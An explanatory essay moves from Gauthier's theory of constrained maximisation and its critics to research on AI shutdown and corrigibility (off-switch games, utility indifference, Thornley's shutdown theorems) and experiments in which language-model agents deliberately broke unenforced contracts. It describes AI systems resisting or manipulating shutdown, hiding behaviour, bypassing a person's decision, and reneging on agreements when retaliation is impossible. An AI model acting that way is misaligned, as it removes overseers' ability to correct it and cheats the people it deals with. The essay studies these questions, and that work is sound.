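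Sugden defends Gauthier against the charge of contradicting game theory. He interprets payoffs as a record of what a player would choose in decisions that involve no other rational agent. Payoffs in this sense put no formal limit on what she may choose in a game, so it is coherent to hold that rational players cooperate. Gauthier's view therefore can't be refuted by definition, but it could still be wrong, and the objection about commitment remains, as a question about what a disposition is.

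MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two accounts of the disposition in Gauthier's book. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes the agent cooperate regardless of what she wants when the time comes. This would explain her behaviour without making it rational or voluntary. Or it might be a new preference, so that she wants to cooperate with others who share it more than she wants the extra point from cheating them. She then cooperates freely and rationally, but nothing constrains her, because she is doing what she most wants. She has in effect given herself a penalty *w* of more than one point for cheating people like herself, so she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. MacIntosh thinks the second reading is better, although Gauthier often writes as if he meant the first.

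Treating the disposition as a mechanism also leaves open why a rational agent would keep it. Once player 1 has recognised player 2 as a constrained maximiser and cooperated, player 2 already has the benefit the disposition was meant to secure. If it was rational for him to adopt the disposition because he gained by it, it is now rational to drop it for the same reason. He might answer that nobody would have trusted a disposition he could drop, so he wanted it to be permanent. That is a good reason to have wished beforehand that he would be unable to change his mind, but not a reason against changing it if he finds that he can. An agent who really is unable to change his mind has, in MacIntosh's words, "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

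Parfit argues against the second premise with an example about threats. You and I are on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. You have become someone who always carries out threats, and you plan to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb. My best defence is to become someone who always ignores threats, since you will see that threatening me is pointless. I succeed, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, I should refuse, even though you will then kill us both.

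Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but he later revised his principle. Under the revised version, it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. This allows me to hand over the coconut, because my disposition has turned out badly. In response, Parfit changes the story so that I would have died some time ago if I had not learned to ignore threats, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has now made my life go better, so the revised principle requires me to refuse the coconut and die, even though rescuers have arrived.

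The obvious repair is to require that the disposition benefit the agent at the time of acting. This deals with the island case but defeats the argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement. But when the time comes to keep it, and they could break it quickly and secretly, they would do better without the disposition, if only for a few minutes. Parfit considers whether Gauthier could reply that a trustworthy person is unable to break her word, and so can't be irrational in keeping it. He thinks this reply fails, because someone who can't bring herself to hand over the coconut still acts irrationally in letting the bomb go off.

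In Parfit's last example, a robber threatens to kill my children unless I open the safe. I take a drug that makes me temporarily insane. The robber sees me take it, knows what it does, and realises that threats won't work. It was rational to take the drug. While I am insane, I burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. Gauthier pointed out that crazy acts might help to convince the robber, but Parfit stipulates that the robber is already convinced. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts is still rational, because it results from a disposition that it pays to have. That is hard to believe, and the example is enough to show that the second premise is false as a general principle.

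Gauthier also argued that we should accept his theory of rationality instead of the standard one because people who accept it do better. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that this argument fails if the standard theory is also a premise. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory is false. If the standard theory is false, its implications about which theory to believe don't matter. Gauthier later dropped the premise and argued for his view directly, but the benefits of believing a theory don't show that it is true.

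### What we should do

Some of these difficulties come from treating cooperation as something a disposition makes an agent do. Sugden suggests seeing it as the conclusion of a different kind of reasoning. He imagines two footballers on the same team, one about to pass and the other about to run. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Before the match, the coach tells them both to go right. One player objects that going right is a good idea only if his teammate does the same, and that the coach has given his teammate no better reason to go right than the one he gave him.

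Neither player is selfish or tempted to cheat, yet best-response reasoning doesn't settle what they should do, since going left is the best reply to a teammate who goes left. The coach asks "What should we do?", while the player asks what he should do given what he expects the other to do. Theorists call the coach's way of thinking team reasoning. Sugden regards constrained maximisation as a version of it, in which the team does what its members would have agreed to in a bargain. In a 2013 essay, Gauthier himself stopped describing cooperation as maximising under a constraint.

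An agent who works out what the two players should do together, and then does her part, doesn't need a mechanism or an extra preference to cooperate. But the football example is easier than the Foole's case. Once a footballer expects his teammate to go right, going right is best for him too, so reasoning as a team and reasoning as an individual lead to the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma they lead to different choices even when a player is certain what the other will do. A Foole can understand the question "What should we do?" and still see no reason to act on the answer.

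### Carrying out a plan

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen (1988) takes up Gauthier's claim that it can be rational to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. He makes the case for cooperation in terms of a resolute agent, who compares complete plans before she starts, adopts the best one, and carries it out even when departing from it would benefit her.

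He contrasts her with a sophisticated agent, who predicts her own future choices and rules out any plan that she wouldn't carry out. Suppose player 2 is sophisticated and wants player 1 to cooperate first. He knows that he would defect afterwards, so a promise is useless, and he gets 2. If he could buy a device for half a point that forced him to cooperate, he would buy it and end up with 6.5. A resolute player 2 plans to cooperate and does so without a device. He gets 7, provided that player 1 can tell he is resolute, and so does better by the sophisticated agent's own standard.

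In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that removes the other player's interests from the problem. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will read your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The rules forbid hypnosis, side bets and anything else that would give you a separate reason to drink.

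Kavka thought you probably couldn't win the money. The reward is for intending to drink, so whether you get it will be settled by tomorrow afternoon, and drinking then will bring you only a day of illness. You know this tonight, and you can't intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do and good reason to avoid.

A resolute agent could plan to drink the toxin and then drink it, which would bring her a million dollars and a day of illness, or she could plan not to drink it and get nothing. She would most like to intend to drink and then not do it, but she can't plan this, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink. She therefore adopts the first plan, wins the money and drinks the toxin.

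Those who favour deciding afresh at each step argue that she gains nothing by drinking. She can't affect what the machine read last night, and if she pours the toxin away, she keeps the million dollars and feels well. Her only reason to drink is that she planned to, and the plan was a means to an end she has already reached. Defenders of drinking reply that people who reason like this never get the million. But the billionaire has chosen to reward people for being ready to make themselves ill for nothing, so it is no surprise that such people end up richer, just as the robber's victim gains by being insane. People who judge plans and people who judge acts can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether she should drink.

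Deciding afresh also has the advantage of letting an agent respond to news. If you learn in the morning that the toxin would kill you, you should pour it away. A resolute agent therefore needs a rule about when to reconsider. She might reconsider only when something happens that she didn't allow for when she made the plan, which would exclude temptations she foresaw. But when I decided to ignore threats, I knew that you might make one in a lapse, so under this rule I would have to ignore your threat and die over a coconut.

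Gauthier's revised principle gives a more sensible result in Parfit's original story. Under this principle, you carry out the plan only if you are still better off than if you had never adopted it. Someone who keeps a promise in the standard example passes this test, because she gets 7 and would have got 2 without the agreement. The winner of the million dollars also passes. I fail it when I refuse the coconut, because I would be alive if I had never started to ignore threats. The rule therefore supports keeping promises but not suicidal defiance. But if you can see that I will give in as soon as a threat becomes deadly, ignoring your milder threats won't protect me, because you will make deadly ones.

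Game theory usually assumes that a rational player re-optimises at every move. This assumption goes beyond requiring consistent preferences, correct beliefs and the ability to calculate, since a resolute player has all of these and can calculate as well as anyone. None of this proves that the resolute player is rational and the player who decides afresh is not.

### When the other side can see the plan

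*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that negotiate with each other, and an appendix turns this idea into a theorem about contracts. Two players have already worked out the terms of a contract. Player 2 either rejects it, which ends the game, or accepts it and does his part. If he accepts, player 1 either complies or exploits him. In the standard example, rejection gives each a payoff of 2, compliance gives each 7, and exploitation gives 8 to player 1 and 1 to player 2.

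The theorem has three conditions:

- Both players prefer mutual compliance to no deal. Here 7 is more than 2.
- Player 2 would rather have no deal than let player 1 exploit him. Here 2 is more than 1.
- Player 2 knows player 1's plan before he decides whether to accept.

If player 1 plans to exploit player 2, he rejects the contract and she gets 2. If she plans to comply, he accepts and she gets 7. Complying is therefore her best plan, and because she is resolute she carries it out, although she could get 8 by exploiting him once he has accepted. A player who reconsiders her plans can't use this argument, because even if she sincerely plans to comply, player 2 knows that she will decide again after he has done his part.

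The argument depends mostly on the condition about knowing the plan. Programs that read each other's code meet this condition by design. Sajja and colleagues suggest the condition can also be reasonable when there is evidence from past conduct, or when one AI agent can simulate another.

Suppose instead that player 2 sees the plan only with probability *t*, and otherwise accepts on trust. A plan to exploit him then brings player 1 an average of 2*t* + 8(1 − *t*) = 8 − 6*t*, while a plan to comply still brings 7. Complying is the better plan only if *t* is at least 1/6. Below that, a resolute player 1 plans to cheat and carries out the plan, just as she would carry out a plan to comply. Her resoluteness makes her predictable if player 2 can see her plan, but doesn't protect him when he has to accept on trust.

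The theorem can also fail when everybody sees everything. Suppose that player 1 could deliver most of what she owes and keep the rest, leaving her with 7.5 and player 2 with 3. He would get only 2 without a contract, so he accepts even though he can see that she will short-change him. Her best plan is then a partial breach. The argument rules out only breaches so large that the victim would have refused the deal.

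Sajja and colleagues prove a similar result for a game in which player 2 can also cheat, by accepting the contract and then exploiting player 1. If she planned to comply whatever he did, he would cheat and leave her with 1, so her best plan is to comply if he complies and defect if he doesn't. He can see this plan, and he complies because that gives him 7, while cheating or rejecting the contract would give him 2. She needs to be resolute only about complying when he complies, because defecting against a cheat is in her interest anyway.

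That deterrent fails late in a contract, as retaliation does in the last round of a repeated game. A customer who withholds the final payment after the last delivery loses nothing. A supplier who foresaw this would have refused the contract if the payment was large, but signed anyway if it was small. Neither deterrent therefore prevents small breaches near the end, and Sajja and colleagues conclude that repeated dealings or other institutions may still be necessary to prevent them.

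### Agreements that nobody made

So far the players have had an actual agreement to keep or break, but Gauthier also wanted his argument to cover agreements that were never made. As Sugden explains, if players can't talk before they choose, a constrained maximiser does her part in the joint strategy they would rationally have agreed on if they could have negotiated a binding contract. Gauthier hoped to derive the rules of morality from a bargain of this kind, which no society has ever made.

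In the standard example, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other can both work out that they would have agreed to cooperate, and each gets 7 without talking. But most real situations offer several ways of dividing the gains, so the imaginary bargain depends on details that nobody has settled, such as who takes part, what each of them knows, and what happens if they fail to agree. Gauthier starts the bargaining from a position in which nobody has gained by making others worse off, but a strong party that would do better by starting from what it can seize has no obvious reason to accept that starting point. If two constrained maximisers imagine different bargains, each may see the other as a cheat, and both will defect.

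The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more basic objection to imaginary contracts in the 1970s. Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you a painting for $100, because I didn't know its value, but you never asked. On Tuesday I discover that it is a masterpiece. The fact that I would have agreed on Monday gives me no reason to sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday. For almost any agreement, we can imagine a situation in which I would have made it, so a theory that requires me to honour imaginary agreements has to explain why one situation counts and the rest don't.

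The arguments for keeping real agreements don't supply that explanation. Player 1 cooperated because of what she expected player 2 to do, and he is better off for it, which lends some support to the claim that he should carry out the plan that persuaded her. But nobody checked that I would keep a bargain with the whole of society before letting me into it, and if I secretly break one of its rules, I lose none of what I gained by seeming likely to follow them. Gauthier answered in the 2013 essay that living by the rules we would have agreed on brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would like to live in such a society, but the Foole asked for a reason that didn't depend on what he liked.

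## When an agent gains by accepting correction

Even the Foole would slow down for a speed limit sign before an unfamiliar bend, because whoever put it up probably knows the road better than he does. Some AI researchers hope to give machines the same kind of reason to let people stop them.

### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't care about survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows that the machine's reasoning can change if it is unsure what its goal should be.

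In their model, a robot is considering an action on behalf of a person. It wants whatever is best for her, so the two share one payoff. The action is worth *U*, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once without giving her a chance to stop it, for a payoff of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. She then either lets it act, for a payoff of *U*, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

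Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once brings 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off brings 0. If it defers to the human, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is never worse than deciding alone, whatever the robot believes about *U*. A person who knows *U* always picks the larger of *U* and 0. Acting at once gives *U* and switching off gives 0, so neither can beat deferring in any single case, and therefore neither can beat it on average:

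E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good. If it sees a 99% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it is worth -10, acting has an expected value of 9.8, while deferring has an expected value of 9.9 because the human would block the action if it were bad.

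Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. The robot learns from the person's choice whether *U* is positive. It would learn nothing from being stopped by lightning, so it still has a reason to protect itself from lightning.

### What the robot has to believe

Real people make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, and the robot gives probability *p* to the action being worth +10 instead of −10. Deferring then brings 10(*p* − *e*) on average, while acting brings 10(2*p* − 1). Deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the probability that acting would be a mistake. The robot therefore defers only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. At *p* = 0.6 it defers if she is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at *p* = 0.99 it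 defers only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time.

A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by deferring to the person, and will refuse if there is any chance that she will choose wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Refusing is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let him switch it off.

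Designers have to limit how uncertain a robot is about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human error, describes the tradeoff. A robot that is too sure of what people want may not let them stop it, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from too much uncertainty grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

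The robot's beliefs can also be wrong. Imagine one that is 99.9% sure its action is good and thinks that the person errs 1% of the time. If she reaches for the switch, the probability that the action is good after all is

(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 91%.

The robot concludes that she has probably made a mistake. That is sensible if its initial confidence was justified, but otherwise it is dangerous. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. Once people can send misleading signals, designers have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar point about the approach behind the off-switch game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning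 (CIRL), in which a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with her. If designers make an error in the reward function, the machine may have no incentive to obey a shutdown command. The paper concludes that the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Neth adds that some agents have reasons to avoid information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that knows it may draw the wrong conclusions from evidence can also be better off avoiding it, and no practical computer can always draw exactly the right conclusions.

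Asking also has to take little time or effort. In the example with +10 and −10, deferring to a person who never errs gains the robot 10(1 − *p*) points. This is 4 points at *p* = 0.6 but only 0.1 at *p* = 0.99, so a small delay could outweigh it. A robot that learns from her decisions has less reason to ask with each one. If it can learn her preferences in other ways, it might even disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and decide for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

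*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but only if the agent treats that goal as settled. The paper calls corrigibility research, including the off-switch result, the strongest reply to its argument. It also suggests that rewarding deference in training might produce agents that reliably accept correction, if what they learn carries over to new situations.

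### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far the person has known everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when she doesn't. In its example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. These are also equally likely, and only the assistant knows which it has. Running the code gives both of them the following payoff, and not running it gives 0.

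| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She expects −1 on version 1.0 and refuses, and she expects 2 on version 2.0 and agrees, so the overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then averages 1. Modern code averages 2.5, because she blocks it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The overall average rises to 1.75.

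The assistant bypasses her here even though they want the same thing and she reasons perfectly. If it asked her about legacy code, she would block the code on version 1.0, where it works, because she can't tell that it's legacy code.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling her exactly which one she has raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks her less often. If the assistant can tell her everything it has seen, it can leave every decision to her, which would raise the average payoff in the example above to 2. But letting it send slightly more informative messages can make it defer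 less.

Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants, so this is a reasonable worry even when the assistant is maximising her own payoff. For example, she might want the assistant to ask before it runs anything on her computer.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set a stricter standard. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, whether or not it agrees, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. It should let them change it or switch it off, and it shouldn't deceive or manipulate them. It should repair its safety devices when they break, or at least report the fault, and any new systems it builds should be corrigible too.

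Before the off-switch game, Soares and colleagues had argued that uncertainty about goals wouldn't be enough to make a machine accept correction. They imagine a machine that is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't cover the mistake its programmers want to correct.

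They also studied a machine with a shutdown button. Suppose running normally is worth 10 points to the machine, and its programmers have an even chance of pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 4, the machine expects 7 points and would give up to 3 to stop them from pressing it. If shutdown is worth 14, it expects 12 and would give up to 2 to make sure they press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that designers can overcome this danger of manipulation.

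The machine is indifferent to the button only if shutdown is worth exactly 10. A technique called utility indifference maintains this balance by giving the machine, when the button is pressed, the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. The machine then won't give up anything to influence the button, even to keep it working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't accept even a slight delay to make sure the machinery also stops when someone presses the button.

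The compensation also gives the machine a reason to press the button itself. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected payoff is 5. It can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Now the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the machine gets 10, so the compensation for shutdown is also 10. The arm therefore raises the machine's expected payoff from 5 to 10.

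Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet them all in every environment of a class where the agent can, among other things, shut itself down or tamper with its own reward. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the alternative is to rank several utilities in strict order of priority, which makes an agent corrigible even if it is certain what people want. Absolute duties have the same structure and the same difficulty with small risks. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead describes a way to modify an existing goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes. The method meets most of the requirements directly, and an extension deals with the requirement that any new agents also be corrigible.

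### Why most preferences give an agent a stake in the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which preferences would lead any capable agent not to tamper with its shutdown button. He starts with an agent that plans at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences and doesn't mind tampering as such. If it loses nothing by tampering, it will try to prevent shutdown whenever it would rather keep running and to cause shutdown whenever it would rather stop.

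A useful agent will usually have a preference between a short run and a long run. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in a run of either length. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent prefers one run to the other.

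Thornley's third theorem is about patience. If an agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 in the next period, it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101. Patience generally makes an agent more useful, but also willing to give up more to control the shutdown button.

Developers might try to train agents to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks nobody could yet be confident that such training had worked. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, talk people out of pressing the button or build a decoy. An unusually large gain might also outweigh the agent's dislike of tampering, just as a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty *w*.

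The argument about the 36 pairs assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping this assumption. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". The agent would prefer 4 facts to 3 in runs of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the longer run if it gained a fact, and this agent wouldn't. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how long it is likely to run. He argues that the agent would be useful and willing to shut down.

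Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to shut down, especially an urgent one, is evidence that something is going badly wrong. An agent that cares at all about people may then prefer to stop, for much the same reason as the robot in the off-switch game. Thorstad accepts that AI systems won't always do what we want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that one would cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it. The argument seems reasonable for catastrophes, because even a slightly benevolent agent would lose a lot by ignoring a correct warning. It is less reassuring about everyday corrections, which a confident agent may well attribute to human error.

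Thorstad also objects that POST can make agents give up large rewards. In an experiment he discusses, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid. In a simple example of the task, a game lasts two steps, but an agent can press a button to extend it to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A POST agent chooses at random between the short and long games, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown. A supporter of POST could answer that the method is supposed to prevent agents from extending their own running time whenever they see a benefit.

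### Advice or constraint?

A robot that defers to a person might be taking advice, where it hears her answer and then decides, or accepting a constraint, where her answer is final. When she is always right, the robot never wants to overrule her, so we can't tell which it is doing.

Neth uses an example to separate listening to a person from letting her decide. A personal assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Letting Alice decide is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her real preference, but only about 39.7 if it is misleading 2% of the time. With that same 2% error rate, asking Alice and then deciding for itself gets Rob 40, because it books the hotel whatever she says. Letting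 Alice decide can therefore leave Rob worse off than booking without asking, while listening to her before making its own decision never does.

Rob therefore lets Alice decide only when it would have followed her answer anyway. Deferring and booking outright have the same result if she says yes. They differ only if she says no, so Rob prefers to defer only if it expects that booking against her wishes would be worse than not booking. Her answer can bind Rob against its own judgment only if Rob learns something new after handing over the decision, for example that she misheard the question.

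An agent that defers in this way is treating the correction as advice. Rob is like the driver who slows down for the sign but speeds up on learning that it is out of date. A corrigible assistant, by contrast, would cancel the booking even if it thought Alice was probably mistaken.

Alice may have good reason to want an assistant that obeys her more often than Rob would choose to. If her answers are misleading 2% of the time and Rob's beliefs are correct, always obeying her loses about 0.3 points on average. But suppose Rob is overconfident and she actually likes only half of the hotels it is 90% sure about, with the good ones still worth 45 on average and the bad ones −5. Booking without asking then yields an average of 20 points, while obeying her yields 22. Rob can't make this comparison itself, because if it knew it was overconfident, it would already be less confident.

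## How AI agents treat rules and contracts in experiments

By 2026, researchers were giving language models contracts to perform and rules to follow, and counting how often the models broke them. The results are relevant to the claim that AI systems are perfect strategic players, which obey a limit only when they are forced to or when breaking it would leave them worse off.

### Catering contracts that nobody enforces

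Sajja and colleagues, who proved the theorem about contracts between players who can see each other's plans, also tested how current models behave. In the main version of their simulation, ContractSim, a caterer supplies pizza, pasta and soup to a customer for 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers the food in even-numbered weeks. There is no court, refund or renegotiation, so if one side breaks the contract, the other can only stop doing its own part.

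The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 180 contracts. The researchers generated the contracts so that bad negotiating couldn't explain a breach. Each model played both roles against three programs with fixed strategies. One always keeps the contract, one never does anything, and one keeps it until it detects a breach and then stops for good. The experiment had 4,860 games in total, including games between the programs for comparison.

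The table shows how often each model broke the contract first in games against the program that stops only after a breach, and how many of those breaches seemed deliberate.

| Role | Model | Games in which it broke the contract first | Breaches judged deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% |
| Customer | GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | 95% |
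| Supplier | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 89% |
| Supplier | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 28% |
| Supplier | GPT-5.6-Sol | 29% | 50% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke nine in ten contracts but met about 83% of its payment obligations. It typically withheld the last payment, due in week 11, after the caterer had delivered everything and could no longer retaliate. This is the last-round problem of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A customer's utility is the money it has left plus the value of the food it has received. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 366, against 344 for a program that broke off only after a breach. A program that never paid got 200, because the caterer then delivered nothing.

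Suppliers face a similar temptation when the customer pays early. In one of the contracts, the customer has paid $173 of the $180 price by week 7, with two of the five deliveries still to come. The ingredients for each delivery cost at least $16, so a caterer that cares only about profit has no reason to make both deliveries for the remaining $7. Claude Opus 5 reasoned much like this in a game that Sajja and colleagues describe. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

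The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each agent's reasoning from the week of its first breach and judge whether the breach was deliberate. It classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate on average, but only 56% of suppliers'. A customer needs only money to comply, whereas a supplier can also run out of ingredients. Most of Gemini's breaches as a supplier were planning failures, so it deliberately broke only about 4% of its contracts in that role, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 5. These labels are preliminary because the classifier went through the cases only once, and 63 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

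Some contracts were hard to keep because ingredients could spoil or fail to arrive, but agents broke easy contracts about as often. In the environments with some uncertainty, the breach rate changed little as the chance that a careful supplier could fulfil the contract rose from 55% to 95%. Clauses that allowed substitute dishes or late deliveries didn't reduce the breach rate either.

The agents quickly stopped performing when their partner broke the contract first. Against the program that never did its part, they stopped in at least 89% of the games where they had the chance. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest, losing about 20 points as a supplier before it stopped.

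### What the agents had been asked to do

These baseline breach rates come from agents that the researchers had told to maximise their own utility or profit, so they don't show that the models disregard contracts by nature. The researchers called this goal each agent's priority, asked the agent to perform the contract in a way that achieved it, and didn't forbid breaking the contract. They also started each game with a fresh agent and told it, falsely, that it had negotiated the contract, so the results describe how agents treat a bargain somebody else made.

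Sajja and colleagues then repeated the games with one extra instruction at a time. One version told the agent to avoid being the first to violate the contract, and to plan ahead so that it wouldn't have to. Another said that this was a repeated game and that a violation might lose it future contracts with the same partner. With either kind of instruction, agents were the first to break the contract in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games. Each agent still played a single game, so the future dealings existed only in its prompt. Telling agents only to plan ahead had no significant effect, which suggests that the request not to break the contract made the difference.

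Keeping the contract cost the agents money. When they received both instructions together, customers' utility fell towards that of the conditionally compliant program, and suppliers earned much less than that program did. The agents' earlier advantage had therefore come largely from breaking the contract.

The researchers also kept the game the same but changed the story from catering to hotel cleaning or AI computing services, and multiplied all the money by 100 or 1,000. An agent that cared only about its payoffs should break the contract equally often in all three versions. Averaged over both roles and all three partner programs, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of catering games, 44% of hotel cleaning games and 57% of AI computing games. GPT-5.6-Sol's rates were 58%, 63% and 70%, while Gemini's stayed between 23% and 27%.

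### Contracts that carry themselves out

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let agents negotiate contracts that a computer then enforces. Their test, CT-Bench, is a two-player board game. Each player has to cross a board of red, blue and green squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for every step. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and both have two green. Players score only if they reach the far corner, which earns them 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. On some boards both players need each other's chips to finish, on others only one does, and on the rest neither does.

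In the version designed to study trust, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps. A player can later refuse to keep its promise, even after receiving all the help it needed. The researchers told every agent to be selfish and to cooperate only when it would strictly benefit. Six models, most of them older and weaker than those in ContractSim, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without a contract, they broke 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba.

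In other games, the agents could first negotiate a contract. In one kind, each player agreed to supply the chips for the other's steps onto particular squares. The computer then transferred the chips automatically, and a player who had run out of the chips it owed scored zero. Wyse and colleagues tested this contract both as code and as an ordinary conversation. In the conversational version, another language model consulted the conversation before each step to decide whether the agreement covered it. In another kind of contract, also written in code, players agreed to share the points they got for finishing.

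| Contract | Games with an agreed contract | Joint score as a share of the maximum | Games in which both finished | Other promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Squares, in code | 80% | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Squares, in conversation | 87% | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Points, in code | 92% | 78% | 62% | 30% |

The last column counts only promises that players made outside the contract, since they couldn't refuse a transfer that the contract covered. Agents broke about three in ten of these promises whichever contract they had. The code contract for squares raised joint scores without making the agents more trustworthy. It replaced promises with automatic transfers that they couldn't refuse, and agents made 38% fewer promises as a result.

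Cooperation fell short even when players couldn't break promises. In another version without contracts, players exchanged chips on the spot, so they didn't have to trust each other, but they still earned only 81% of the maximum. Contracts made in conversation failed for yet another reason. The model that interpreted them made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. But on boards where both players needed help, their contracts usually covered slightly too few squares for both to finish, and the agents then made too few further deals. When agents declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the code contract.

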